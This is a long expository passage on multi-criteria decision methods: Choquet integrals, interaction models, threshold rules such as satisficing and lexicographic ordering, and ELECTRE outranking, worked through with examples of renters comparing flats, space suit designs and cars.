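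*BACQ* (Barbaresco, Nowak and colleagues, 2024), which describes a French programme for scoring quantum computers on tasks that matter to industry, relies on the same inference. Its example uses two tests, each based on a hard optimisation problem about networks. The team judges that a machine good at only one test is nearly as good as a machine good at both, because machines that do well on one usually do well on the other. A customer who needs to solve both kinds of problem would disagree, and the team notes that users can enter other preferences. The interaction made no difference to the ranking in the example. The newer machine dominates, scoring 140 and 110 against the older one's 70 on both tests, so any sensible formula puts it first.

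### Too many weights

A capacity for n criteria has 2ⁿ − 2 weights to set, since the weights of the empty group and the full set are fixed. This is 6 weights for three subjects and 1,022 for ten, whereas a weighted sum of ten criteria has 9 free weights.

The usual compromise is to allow interactions between pairs only. Analysts call such a capacity 2-additive. The Choquet integral then has one term for each criterion and one for each pair:

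m₁s₁ + m₂s₂ + … + m₁₂ × min(s₁, s₂) + m₁₃ × min(s₁, s₃) + …

Each m for a pair is the pair's weight minus the weights of its two members. With ten criteria there are 54 free numbers. The function x + y + min(x, y), the earlier example of preferences that no sum can represent, has this form once we divide it by 3.

The lower of two scores equals their average minus half the gap between them, so the pairwise formula can also be written as a weighted sum minus a correction for each pair of criteria. The weights are the Shapley indices, and each correction is half the pair's interaction index times the gap between its two scores. A gap therefore lowers the total when the criteria are complements and raises it when they are substitutes.

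Barbaresco and colleagues ask an expert to rank imaginary options that are good on one or two criteria and bad on the rest. The expert then rates how strongly they prefer one option to another, from "very weak" to "extreme", and an algorithm calculates the weights.

*On the Choquet multiple criteria preference aggregation model* reports how experts handled questions of this kind. An Italian municipality was considering five plans for an abandoned quarry, including a forest, a wetland and a recreation centre. The six criteria would have required 62 weights, but the researchers reduced these to eight by allowing only two pairs to interact. They treated low cost and good environmental effects as complements, because clean projects are rarely cheap. They treated the area returned to nature and the environmental effects as substitutes, because projects that do well on one often do well on the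 other.

Three experts, in economics, environmental engineering and landscape ecology, each received eight cards. Each card described an imaginary project with the best level on one criterion, or on both criteria in one of the two pairs, and the worst level on everything else. The experts ranked the cards, put blank cards between them to indicate larger gaps, and said how many times better the top project was than the bottom one. They did this first separately and then as a group, for four versions of the cost and area scales.

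The experts liked the cards, but found the imaginary projects so unrealistic that they thought other rankings could also be justified. Their answers didn't always fit the interactions they had described. In one version, a large natural area and good environmental effects got 27.7 points each from the group's cards but 67.75 together. This is more than their sum, which made them complements, although the experts had said that they overlap. In another version, low cost and good environmental effects got 90 points together, one less than the sum of their separate scores, although the experts had called them complements. The ecologist's cards had a similar small discrepancy in one version.

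The one-point discrepancy is probably noise, since adding or removing one blank card would shift the points by more than that. The 12-point discrepancy is harder to dismiss. The experts had justified both interactions by describing which projects are common, but they gave different answers when they had to say what they valued. The researchers concluded that it is hard to reach robust conclusions with the Choquet integral once one allows for the arbitrary choices involved in using it.

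An analyst can avoid these questions by fitting the capacity to examples that the client has rated. Grabisch's algorithm for this starts from equal weights and no interaction, and changes only the weights that the examples affect, so with few examples the result stays close to a plain average.

### One scale for everything

The Choquet integral sorts an option's scores, so it has to compare a score on one criterion with a score on another. A weighted sum requires knowing how much a point of literature is worth in points of physics, but not whether a 15 in literature is as good as a 15 in physics.

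Suppose the literature teacher becomes stricter and gives everyone 2 points less. Every weighted sum falls by 0.5, and the order stays the same. The Choquet integrals change by different amounts:

| Student | Literature mark | Choquet integral before | Choquet integral after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, now 8 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| B | 18, now 16 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| C | 15, now 13 | 14.9 | 13.95 |

B has overtaken A, although neither student's work has changed. Literature was A's lowest mark, so all three subjects reach it and together have the full weight of 1. A's lead in the two sciences makes up for only half of what A loses. Literature was B's highest mark, and each point of it counted for only 0.3.

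Exam marks at least look comparable. With cars, as Corrente and colleagues point out, the person would have to judge whether a top speed of 200 km/h is as satisfying as a price of €35,000. This is more demanding than judging a trade-off, because the person has to match two levels of satisfaction rather than two improvements.

Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick (2008), in *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria*, propose fixing two levels on each criterion that mean the same thing across all criteria. "Neutral" is neither attractive nor repulsive, and scores 0. "Good" is completely satisfying, even if better levels exist, and scores 1. The weight of a group of criteria is then the value of an option that is good on every criterion in the group and neutral on the rest. This gives the weights a clear meaning, but the result depends on whether the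 person can choose a "good" level that is equally satisfying on every criterion. For the quantum computers, Barbaresco and colleagues set "good" at 1,000 on both tests and describe this figure as an arbitrary reference point.

The quarry researchers had the same difficulty. Their three experts agreed quickly on which areas of natural land were a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the scale of satisfaction, but found the same exercise much harder for costs, which ran from €21,000 to over €1.1 million. Misplacing the zero point of the cost scale would not affect the ranking in a weighted sum, but it can in a Choquet integral.

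### Bonuses and penalties for pairs

One way to allow for interactions without a common scale is to start from an additive value function and adjust it for particular pairs. Corrente and colleagues describe such a method, called UTA-GMS-INT. If two criteria interact positively and an option does well on both, the option gets a bonus. If they interact negatively, it gets a penalty. The general formula is

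V(a) = v₁(s₁(a)) + … + vₙ(sₙ(a)) + bonuses − penalties.

Suppose a fast processor adds 0.2 to a computer's value and having many processor cores adds 0.15. If the buyer considers them partial substitutes, a computer with both might get a penalty of 0.1, and the two together would add 0.25 instead of 0.35. The penalty applies to the combination of the two levels, each measured on its own scale, so the buyer doesn't have to decide whether a certain speed is as good as a certain number of cores.

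The penalty can't be larger than 0.15, because otherwise adding cores to a fast computer would lower its score. *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (Liu, Kadziński and colleagues, 2019) gives the general form of this condition. The paper divides the range of each criterion into intervals and assigns each pair of intervals its own bonus or penalty. A bonus grows as the option's scores rise through the two intervals. The condition is that when an option reaches a new interval on one criterion, the penalties this adds, summed over the intervals it has reached on the other, don't exceed the value it gains.

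If a criterion can interact with several others, the analyst has to check a condition like this for every group of criteria. To avoid that, Liu and colleagues let each criterion interact with at most one other. This makes the model easier to fit and to read, but it excludes some reasonable preferences. For example, if a renter cares more about quiet when the commute is short, and also when there is a garden, the model can include only one of those interactions.

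In these methods, a computer finds the curves, bonuses and penalties from examples. The person compares a few options they know well, or sorts past cases into classes such as good and bad credit risks. Usually many value functions fit the examples, and they may rank new options differently, so Corrente and colleagues use all of them. One option is *necessarily* preferred to another if it scores at least as high under every value function that fits, and *possibly* preferred if it does so under at least one. More functions fit when interactions are allowed, so the person has to supply more examples to get as many necessary preferences as from an additive model.

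Liu and colleagues tested their method by predicting the class of each option in nine public data sets. They report that it compared favourably with UTADIS, a classical additive method, and with a method based on the Choquet integral. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interactions, because the new method also guards against overfitting and assigns options to classes in a new way. Grabisch cites a similar result from 1985, when Ishii and Sugeno predicted the strength of wooden beams from four kinds of measurement. They used the Sugeno integral, a relative of the Choquet integral that replaces adding and multiplying with minimums and maximums, and it predicted much better than a weighted average.

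Both tests had right answers to check against, such as the force that broke the beam. A renter's choice of flat has no right answer, so a model that fits the renter's past choices more closely may be capturing either a real interaction or noise in those choices.

### Sums over overlapping groups

Generalised additive independence allows any kind of interaction within small groups of criteria and adds up the results. The groups may overlap. For a renter who cares about rent, commute, quiet and a garden, the value function might be

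V = f(rent) + g(commute, quiet) + h(quiet, garden).

Here f is an ordinary curve, but g and h are tables with an entry for each combination of levels. Quiet appears in both tables because it affects how much the renter enjoys free evenings at home and how much they enjoy a garden.

| | Quiet flat | Noisy flat |
|---|---|---|
| g: short commute | 4 | 1 |
| g: long commute | 3 | 0.75 |
| h: garden | 2 | 0.5 |
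| h: no garden | 0 | 0 |

In a quiet flat, a short commute is worth 4 and a garden is worth 2, so a flat with both scores 6 plus the value of its rent. In a noisy flat, the same commute and garden are worth 1 and 0.5, or 1.5 together. The renter will pay more for a short commute if the flat is quiet, and the extra amount is the same with or without a garden.

The numbers in a table can follow any pattern, so the model can represent the diner who wants white wine with fish and red wine with beef. The levels don't need a common scale, or even an order. The pairwise Choquet integral is a special case in which every pair of criteria forms a group and each table contains a multiple of the lower score. The models with bonuses and penalties are also special cases.

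Using overlapping groups is a milder version of merging criteria. Replacing commute and quiet with "restful hours" works well unless quiet also affects the value of the garden, which then has to be merged too. With overlapping groups, quiet can be in one table with commute and another with the garden, so each table stays small. If each of the four criteria has five levels, a single table covering all four has 625 entries, while the formula above needs 5 + 25 + 25 = 55.

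The formula is justified for risky choices if the renter is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities for rent, for each combination of commute and quiet, and for each combination of quiet and garden. This condition extends the test with two coin tosses. Suppose the rent is fixed and the flat is certain to be quiet. One toss gives a short commute and a garden on heads, and a long commute and no garden on tails. The other gives a short commute and no garden on heads, and a long commute and a garden on tails. If the renter prefers one of these tosses, the formula needs a group that contains both commute and garden.

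Because the groups overlap, different tables can give the same totals. For example, adding 1 to every entry for a quiet flat in g and subtracting 1 from every entry for a quiet flat in h leaves all the totals unchanged. An analyst therefore can't read the value of quiet from either table alone, and has to fix a reference level before asking the renter about one group at a time. The analyst also has to know which criteria belong together. If they leave out a group, the formula treats criteria as independent when they interact for the renter. If they include too many, the tables grow until the renter is in effect rating whole flats.

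## Pass marks, strict priorities and other threshold rules

Most of the formulas so far allow compensation, so they don't suit the renter who won't live beside a motorway however low the rent. Threshold rules restrict compensation or rule it out. A threshold is a level of a criterion at which the verdict changes abruptly, and the rules differ in which thresholds an option has to reach.

### Four rules

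- The conjunctive rule accepts an option only if it reaches a pass mark on every criterion. A driving test with a theory part and a practical part works this way.
- The disjunctive rule accepts an option that reaches the mark on at least one criterion. A scout might sign a footballer who is exceptional at either scoring or defending.
- The lexicographic rule ranks options by strict priority. The most important criterion decides, and the next one counts only if two options tie on it. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use the second letter only to break ties.
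- Sorting by profiles puts options into classes. A profile is a list of marks, one for each criterion. An option gets into the class above a profile if the criteria on which it reaches the marks carry enough weight between them.

The three flats, with their scores for price, commute and quiet, come out differently under each:

| Rule | Setting | A (9, 9, 1) | B (6, 6, 6) | C (8, 3, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
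| Conjunctive | at least 3 on everything | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| Disjunctive | at least 8 on anything | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| Lexicographic | quiet, then price, then commute | third | second | first |
| Sorting by profiles | 8s for "good", 5s for "acceptable", required weight 0.6 | good | acceptable | acceptable |

The conjunctive rule excludes A because of the noise but doesn't choose between B and C. If the renter then adds up each remaining flat's scores, B wins by 6.0 to 5.8.

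In the sorting example, A counts as good because it scores at least 8 on price and commute, which together carry 0.8 of the weight. An option gets a criterion's full weight by reaching the mark, and exceeding the mark by five points adds nothing. Decision analysts call this method MR-Sort, short for majority-rule sorting. If the renter raised the required weight from 0.6 to 1, sorting would become the conjunctive rule. If they lowered it to 0.2, the weight of quiet, it would become the disjunctive rule.

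### Satisficing

The psychologist Clyde Coombs named the conjunctive and disjunctive rules in 1951. *Probabilistic Subset-Conjunctive Models for Heterogeneous Consumers* (Jedidi and Kohli, 2005) quotes his description of conjunctive behaviour, in which "several attributes are required, each to a minimum degree".

The economist Herbert Simon arrived at the conjunctive rule differently in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He thought people lack the information and computing power to find the best option, and proposed that they look for a satisfactory one. Someone comparing jobs on salary, climate and prestige sets an aspiration level for each and accepts a job that reaches them all. If the options turn up one at a time, the person takes the first that passes. Simon later called this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

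Looking for a good enough option instead of the best one can greatly reduce the search. Simon tried this on two middle-game chess positions, looking for a clearly winning line. There were about 10²⁴ legal sequences sixteen moves ahead, and Simon had to examine fewer than 100.

There may be no option that passes, or several. Simon's answer was that aspiration levels rise when good options are easy to find and fall when good options are scarce, though a persistent person may keep the levels the same and search for longer.

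In 1964 Robyn Dawes applied the conjunctive and disjunctive rules to the selection of people. In 1970 Hillel Einhorn approximated both with curved functions, which fitted certain decision data better than a linear model did. According to Ogilvie's *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing* (1978), Einhorn also showed that the conjunctive rule is more appropriate when wrongly accepting an option has serious consequences. A hospital hiring a surgeon, for example, has more reason to insist on minimums than a magazine hiring a freelance writer for one article.

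Shoppers also seem to use strict priority, though usually in a modified form. Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, studied people's ratings of imaginary notebook computers. They classified two thirds of the people as using some kind of lexicographic rule, but only one in five as using the standard one. One person ranked Dell and Compaq equally, above an unknown brand. Another put Dell computers first, then looked at price, and only then preferred Compaq to the unknown brand.

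### Reasons for having a threshold

Some thresholds are physical or financial limits. A sofa that doesn't fit through the door is no use at any price, and a renter can't take a flat that costs more than they earn. Others come from the law or a buyer's rules. A British landlord can't offer a lower rent in place of the yearly gas safety check. In World Bank procurement, evaluators open the price envelopes only of bidders whose technical bids meet the requirements.

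Rights are a moral version of a threshold rule. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that a right limits what anyone may do to a person, whatever good would come of violating it. On that view, a planner comparing routes for a road should rule out any route that violates someone's rights before scoring the rest. Giving rights a very large weight wouldn't have the same effect, because enough time saved for enough drivers could still outweigh them.

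Another argument for thresholds is that they require less information. MacCrimmon (1968), in *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives*, points out that minimums and priorities don't require a numerical scale, let alone one that makes criteria comparable. An official can know that "high" accuracy is better than "average" without knowing by how much. MacCrimmon also thought weighted sums too laborious when the figures are uncertain. With eight criteria, each known only as a range, the highest and lowest figures combine in 256 ways for every option. But an analyst needs only two of those sums to find an option's range of totals, one using all the worst figures and one using all the best.

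Jason Cohen, who writes for software companies, makes a similar complaint about false precision in Smart Bear's *Binstack*. Scores for "potential revenue" are guesses, and multiplying them by weights produces totals that differ mostly because of error. Cohen suggests that the team define a material effect on each criterion, such as 10 per cent more revenue, and give each idea a tick if it meets that threshold and a blank if it doesn't. The team then ranks the criteria in strict order and, starting with the most important, eliminates ideas that lack a tick. This makes the choice easy to explain to colleagues whose ideas lost.

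A pass mark doesn't remove the estimation error, because the team still has to guess whether an idea will bring in 10 per cent more revenue. A wrong guess now has no effect if the idea is far from the mark, but a much larger effect than before if it is close. If the renter misjudges a flat's quietness by one point, the weighted sum changes by only 0.2, but a pass mark may rule the flat out.

A pass mark can also be calculated. Simon shows this for someone selling a house who has to accept or refuse each day's offer before seeing the next. The right minimum is the price the seller can expect on average by waiting. Suppose a renter sees one flat a day for three days under the same rule and has to take the third if they refuse the first two. Let the total scores be utilities, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. The third flat is worth 5 on average, so the renter should take the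 second only if it scores above 5. Waiting for the second day is then worth ½ × 7.5 + ½ × 5 = 6.25, so the renter should take the first flat only if it scores above 6.25. This justifies a pass mark only for the total, not for each criterion.

### How far weights can imitate these rules

Suppose a renter has three yes-or-no criteria in strict order of priority: the landlord allows pets, there is a garden, and there is parking. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 rank flats exactly as the strict priorities do. A flat that allows pets but has no garden or parking scores 4, while one that has both but doesn't allow pets scores 3. Each of the eight possible combinations gets a different total from 0 to 7.

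This works because each weight is larger than the sum of the weights below it. Kohli and Jedidi give the general condition for criteria with a limited number of levels. The smallest step on a criterion, times its weight, must exceed the combined effect of moving every lower criterion from its worst level to its best. For whole-number scores from 0 to 10, weights of 121, 11 and 1 are enough, since 11 is more than 10 and 121 is more than 110 + 10. Converting clock times to seconds keeps them in order for the same reason, since an hour is 3,600 seconds, one more than 59 minutes and 59 seconds.

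Weights of 100, 10 and 1 rank the eight kinds of flat in the same order as weights of 4, 2 and 1, so the size of the numbers carries almost no information and they can't be used as exchange rates between criteria. Kohli and Jedidi therefore warn against reading such weights as the values people place on the criteria.

On continuous scales, no value function, weighted or not, can reproduce a strict priority rule, such as ranking flats by price score and using quiet only to break ties. Gerard Debreu pointed this out in 1954, and Dean gives a short proof in *Utility Maximization 2*.

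1. Take any price score p. The flat with a quiet score of 2 must have a higher value than the flat with a quiet score of 1, so there is an interval between u(p, 1) and u(p, 2).
2. Take a better price score q. Even its noisier flat must beat the quieter flat at p, so u(q, 1) is greater than u(p, 2). The interval for q therefore lies entirely above the interval for p.
3. Every price score thus has an interval of its own, and no two intervals overlap. Each contains at least one fraction, so each price score has a fraction that belongs to no other.
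4. That is impossible. A list can include every fraction, but no list can include every point on a continuous scale, so there are not enough fractions to go round.

In practice rent is measured to some smallest unit, so suitable weights exist, but they are extreme. If the commute ranges from 20 to 70 minutes, one pound of rent must outweigh 50 minutes of commuting when rent is in whole pounds, and one penny must do so when rent is in pence.

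A weighted sum of raw scores can't reproduce a pass mark on every criterion, even when the scores are whole numbers. With two criteria and a pass mark of 3, the rule accepts (3, 3) and rejects (10, 2) and (2, 10). The average of the two rejected options is (6, 6), which is higher than (3, 3) on both criteria. So under any weights, at least one rejected option has a higher total than the accepted one, and no cut-off can separate them correctly.

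Adding works if the analyst first turns each score into a pass or a fail, so that an option gets one point for each criterion it passes. The conjunctive rule requires a point for every criterion, and the disjunctive rule requires at least one point. Jedidi and Kohli study the rules in between, which require some minimum number of passes. When they fitted these rules to the computer choices of 297 people, the version that required passes on four of five criteria fitted best.

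### Temple's pass-or-fail method

Elliot Temple, who denies that unlike factors have general conversion rates, proposes using the conjunctive rule for all decisions. For each criterion, the person asks whether the option is good enough for their goal, scoring yes as 1 and no as 0. They then multiply the scores, and the product is 1 only if every answer is yes.

Temple argues that this conversion, unlike the others, has a right answer. Whether a pet costs more than the buyer's budget, for example, is a matter of fact. The verdict is also stable, because a small change in price rarely pushes it over the budget, whereas any change in a score changes a weighted sum. Temple also thinks that most things in a working system are already good enough, so improving them wastes effort. That idea comes from the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt, who advised a man thinking of buying a boat to look for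 a solution to each drawback and to buy the boat only if he could solve them all.

Multiplying the 1s and 0s gives the same verdict on every option as adding them and requiring the full total. The method avoids conversion rates by reducing each score to a pass or a fail, but this also discards the information needed to pick the best option. With a pass mark of 3, for example, flats B and C both come out as 1.

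Temple answers that most goals have many solutions and that choosing among them is seldom worth the time. When it is, a person can adopt a more ambitious goal or take the acceptable option that does best on a single factor.

Neither suggestion removes the trade-off. If the renter raises the mark for commute from 3 to 4, C drops out and B wins. If they raise the mark for price to 7 instead, B drops out and C wins. The cheapest acceptable flat is C, and the one with the shortest commute is B. In each case the renter has to decide whether price or commute matters more here, which is the comparison Temple wanted to avoid.

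Critics have also called the marks arbitrary. Temple replies that goals contain natural breakpoints, such as a budget. Some do, but a renter with a limit of £1,300 a month might well consider a flat for £1,310 if it were quieter and closer to work. That renter's limit depends on the other criteria, so a fixed mark for rent misrepresents it, just as a fixed weight would. Temple's method suits people whose limits don't change with the other criteria.

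### A tenth of a point

The clearest objection to pass marks is that a tiny shortfall on one criterion can outweigh large advantages on the others. With a pass mark of 3, the conjunctive rule rejects a flat that scores 10 on price, 10 on commute and 2.9 on quiet, but accepts one that scores 3 on all three. With the renter's weights, the rejected flat totals 8.58 and the accepted one 3.

MacCrimmon gives a fuller example, with five imaginary space suit designs and eight criteria. The mission requires at least average mobility and three hours of life support, along with six other minimums. Design III is the best of the five on comfort, life support, pressurisation, heat and radiation, but it is rejected because its mobility is only poor to fair. Design I has the best mobility, but it is also rejected because it can support life for at most two hours.

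Before rejecting designs that fall below a minimum, MacCrimmon asks whether engineers could fix the weak point without pushing something else below its minimum. Design III, for example, has four to five hours of life support, so they might remove some of that equipment to make the suit easier to move in. MacCrimmon also asks whether the mission could succeed with a lower minimum, which amounts to asking whether the original threshold was really necessary.

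### Moving the mark

The verdict can also depend heavily on where the mark lies. Suppose the renter applies the same mark to all three criteria and adds up the scores of whichever flats pass:

| Pass mark | Flats that pass | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | A, B and C | A |
| 2 or 3 | B and C | B |
| 4, 5 or 6 | B | B |
| 7 or more | none | none |

Here B wins over a wide range, which is reassuring. The example in A Smart Bear is less stable. Two characters in a game score (8, 5, 2, 5) and (5, 7, 6, 2) for health, strength, speed and endurance, and each totals 20. Cohen counts a score of 6 or more as material, so the second character wins with two material scores to one. With a mark of 5, Cohen notes, they tie at three each. They also tie with a mark of 7, at one each, and the first character wins with a mark of 8. Cohen suggests that the mark of 5 may be too low, but that reasoning would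 support 8 as well as 6.

If each criterion has its own pass mark, the renter can make any undominated option the only one to pass by setting the marks equal to its scores. A rival would have to match or beat it on every criterion, so it would either have identical scores or dominate it. Pass marks can therefore select the balanced option S from the earlier example, which no weights could, but they can select P, Q or R just as easily. As with value curves, the renter should set the marks before seeing which option they select.

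### Criteria that almost never count

Strict priority has the opposite fault to the weighted sum, because it gives the criteria at the bottom of the list hardly any influence. If two options have independent whole-number scores from 0 to 10, all equally likely, they tie on the top criterion one time in 11. The second criterion therefore plays a part in 9 per cent of comparisons and the third in less than 1 per cent. More precise measurement makes ties rarer and reduces the influence of the lower criteria further. With scores measured to a tenth of a point, even the second criterion plays a part in only about 1 per cent of comparisons.

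With yes-or-no criteria, the second one counts in half of all such comparisons and the third in a quarter. That is a good reason to combine strict priority with pass marks, as Cohen does. John Rawls saw the same problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which puts basic liberties strictly ahead of economic advantage. He remarked that later principles never come into play unless the earlier ones make definite demands that a society can meet. Basic liberties can come first because a society can fully secure them and then turn to the economy, whereas a criterion like "as much liberty as possible" would leave nothing for the later principles to decide.

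Another remedy is to treat small differences as ties, but this can make preferences run in a circle, as Amos Tversky showed in 1969. Suppose quiet comes first, price second, and a one-point difference in quiet counts as a tie:

| Flat | Quiet | Price |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 8 |
| Y | 6 | 6 |
| Z | 7 | 4 |

X beats Y on price, and Y beats Z on price, but Z beats X because it is two points quieter. Whichever flat the renter picks, they prefer another. Fixed bands avoid this cycle. If every score of 5 or more counts as quiet enough, all three flats tie on quiet, and X wins on price.

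### Screening first and adding afterwards

The usual compromise is to set pass marks on the criteria that need them, discard the options that fail, and rank the remaining options by weighted sum. For the flats, this excludes A and then picks B. The renter can discard dominated options before or after screening with the same result, because any flat that dominates another also passes every mark that the other passes.

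MacCrimmon recommends a version that doesn't add scores. In the space suit example, the minimums leave designs II, IV and V. Design II dominates V, and strict priority for life support then favours II over IV, which provides at most three hours of it. MacCrimmon argues that strict priority is less arbitrary at this stage because every remaining design has already met a minimum on all eight criteria. But once life support separates the finalists, strict priority ignores the other seven criteria, which a weighted sum would include.

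Screening options with a pass mark and then adding their weighted scores assumes that people's willingness to trade changes suddenly at the mark. An option scoring 2.9 for quiet is rejected however low its rent, while at 3.1, half a point on price makes up for a full point of quiet. Few people's feelings about noise change so sharply. If the mark stands for something continuous, like annoyance, the value curve for quiet should also be steep just above it. If it stands for a legal limit, the sharp change is correct.

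Screening out an option can also change the scales. Suppose a spreadsheet rescales each criterion from 0 for the worst remaining flat to 10 for the best. After A drops out, B scores (0, 10, 0) and C scores (10, 0, 10). With the old weights, C now beats B by 6 to 4, although B was ahead on the original scale. As when the range of rents doubled, the old weights no longer fit the new scales, so the renter should either keep the original scales or answer the swing-weighting questions again for the remaining flats.

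Excluded options are also worth keeping in the table. Flat A's total of 7.4 is 1.4 points above B's, which is equivalent to 3.5 points of price. At the earlier rate of £50 a month per point of price, insisting on a quiet flat costs this renter the equivalent of £175 a month. The analyst can then ask how much cheaper A would have to be before the renter put up with the noise. If the renter names a sum, their value curve for quiet is steep, and the analyst should use that curve instead of the pass mark. If no sum is enough, the pass mark should stay.

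## Outranking: comparing options in pairs

A value function gives every flat a number, so any two flats can be ranked, and the ranking is never circular. Outranking methods give up both guarantees. They compare options two at a time and test whether there is enough support for the claim that the first is at least as good as the second. The claim may hold in one direction, both or neither.

The French researcher Bernard Roy developed the first outranking method in the late 1960s, after value functions had proved hard to use on practical problems. In Roy's definition, which Bouyssou reports in *Outranking Methods*, one option outranks another if there are enough arguments that it is at least as good and no essential reason to reject that conclusion.

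### Differences too small to notice

The best-known argument against ranking everything comes from Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). Someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. They are given 401 cups that run from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so the person is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, as equality is, they would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, which contradicts their preference for one cube.

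An analyst can account for the example and still add scores by counting one flat as better only if its total is ahead by more than a fixed margin. But Bouyssou and colleagues show that the margin makes it harder to find out a person's preferences. Suppose each of ten criteria adds between 0 and 1 to the total, and the person notices only differences of more than 1. Two options that differ on a single criterion then always tie, so the analyst learns nothing by asking about one criterion at a time. The analyst instead has to ask how options with each level of a criterion compare with options that differ on several criteria.

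Roy himself was concerned more with data than with taste. Roy (1991), in *The Outranking Approach and the Foundations of ELECTRE Methods*, compares an option's scores to a map and the option to the territory. Thierry, the student choosing a sports car, estimated the cost of the Nissan at €16,973 and that of the Renault 19 at €16,966. Both figures include four years of petrol, based on a guess that he would drive 12,000 km a year, so the €7 difference between them is meaningless.

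### How an ELECTRE method works

Roy's methods are known as the ELECTRE family. The version called ELECTRE IS tests the claim that option a is at least as good as option b as follows:

1. Set three thresholds for each criterion. The indifference threshold q is the largest shortfall that doesn't matter. The preference threshold p is the shortfall beyond which the other option is clearly better. The veto threshold v is a shortfall so large that no merits elsewhere can make up for it.
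2. Add up the weights of the criteria that support the claim. The total is the concordance index. A criterion contributes its full weight if a is behind by no more than q, and nothing if a is behind by p or more. In between, a shortfall of d earns the fraction (p − d)/(p − q) of the weight.
3. Look for discordance, which means criteria on which a is clearly worse. If any of these shortfalls reaches the veto threshold, reject the claim.
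4. Accept the claim if there is no veto and the index reaches a chosen concordance level. Roy suggests a level between 3/5 and 4/5.

The analyst then tests the opposite claim, that b is at least as good as a. If only one claim passes, the option it favors is better, or at least presumed better. If both pass, the options are indifferent. If neither does, they are incomparable.

Suppose the renter sets the concordance level at 0.6, the veto at a shortfall of 4 points, the indifference threshold at half a point and the preference threshold at one point. The scores are whole numbers, so each criterion contributes either all of its weight or none.

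| Claim | Criteria in favour | Weight | Largest shortfall | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is at least as good as B | price, commute | 0.8 | 5 on quiet | vetoed |
| A is at least as good as C | price, commute | 0.8 | 6 on quiet | vetoed |
| B is at least as good as A | quiet | 0.2 | 3 on price and commute | too little weight |
| B is at least as good as C | commute | 0.4 | 2 on price | too little weight |
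| C is at least as good as A | quiet | 0.2 | 6 on commute | too little weight, and vetoed |
| C is at least as good as B | price, quiet | 0.6 | 3 on commute | accepted |

C outranks B, and A is not comparable with either. The weighted sum put A first. It put B just above C because B's 3-point lead on commute adds 1.2, while C's leads on price and quiet add 0.8 and 0.2, a total of 1.0. In the outranking test, C beats B because it is ahead on two of the three criteria, and the size of a lead doesn't matter unless it triggers a veto.

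Unlike a pass mark, the veto depends on the rival. A's score of 1 for quiet would fail any pass mark above 1, but it would not stop A from outranking a flat that scored 4. The veto only stops A from outranking much quieter flats and does not eliminate A.

### Weights as votes

In a weighted sum, weights are exchange rates between points, so they have to change when the scales do. In outranking, they are closer to votes, and Roy compares a criterion's weight to the number of representatives who support its point of view. If the renter stretches the price scale, the outranking weights stay the same as long as the thresholds still represent the same sums of money.

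Carrying weights over from one method to the other is therefore a mistake. Bouyssou and colleagues tried this with the weights Thierry had used in a weighted sum, which gave acceleration and pick-up a combined 0.6 of the total. With those weights as votes, no car could have outranked one that was better on both, even one with very bad brakes. Thierry had already ruled out powerful cars with poor brakes, so the researchers chose more even weights, in the ratio 10:8:6:6:6, with cost weighted most heavily.

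Small differences between votes may also have no effect. With the renter's weights and a level of 0.6, any two criteria together can carry a claim, but no single criterion can. Three equal weights would give the same result, so quiet has as much power as price despite having half the weight. If the renter raises the level to 0.7, price and commute together can still carry a claim, but quiet can no longer help either of them do so, and its only remaining influence is the veto.

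Bouyssou suggests setting weights by asking the renter to compare realistic imaginary options. Suppose the renter agrees that a flat slightly ahead on price and quiet is at least as good as one slightly ahead on commute, but not the reverse. Then the combined weight of price and quiet must reach the concordance level, and the weight of commute alone must fall below it. To set the veto for quiet, the analyst describes a flat that is better than another on everything except quiet, where it has one of the worst scores and the other has one of the best. If the renter still accepts it as at least as good, quiet needs no veto. If not, the analyst narrows the gap in quiet until the renter accepts it, and sets the veto threshold just above that gap.

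Votes limit compensation in two ways. C would still outrank B if its price score were 7 or 10 instead of 8, because the votes would not change. And A could not outrank B, however low its rent was.

### Majorities that run in a circle

Now a fourth flat, G, comes on the market, with scores of 5 for price, 5 for commute and 8 for quiet. Its weighted sum is 5.6, the lowest of the four. With the same thresholds as before:

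| Claim | Criteria in favour | Weight | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is at least as good as B | price, quiet | 0.6 | 3 on commute |
| B is at least as good as G | price, commute | 0.8 | 2 on quiet |
| G is at least as good as C | commute, quiet | 0.6 | 3 on price |

All three claims pass and none of the reverse claims does, so C beats B, B beats G and G beats C. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in elections, with voters in place of criteria.

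Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem on voting implies that better rules for counting votes can't solve this in general. Suppose a rule compares options two at a time, uses only the order in which each criterion ranks the pair, and respects unanimity. If there are at least three options and the rule produces a consistent ranking whatever the orders on the criteria, then one criterion must be a dictator: whenever it ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does too. Strict priority among criteria is one such rule. Avoiding a dictator means accepting cycles or gaps in the ranking, or using the size of differences.

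One response is to require a larger majority. At a level above 0.6, only B's win over G remains, and above 0.8 no wins do. Requiring a larger majority also removed the cycles among Thierry's fourteen cars. When three of the five criteria were enough, Bouyssou and colleagues found a cycle through all fourteen cars, and when they required four, there were no cycles. With the uneven weights, a level of 0.60 left a cycle through all but one of the cars, and a level of 0.65 left no cycles.

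ELECTRE I, the original version, instead treats all the options in a cycle as equivalent. It then looks for the kernel, a set of options that don't outrank each other, chosen so that every option outside the set is outranked by at least one inside it. After the cycles are merged, there is always exactly one kernel. For the first three flats it is A and C, because C outranks B. For the cars at a level of 0.65 it is the Nissan, the Renault 19 and the faster of the two Peugeot 309s.

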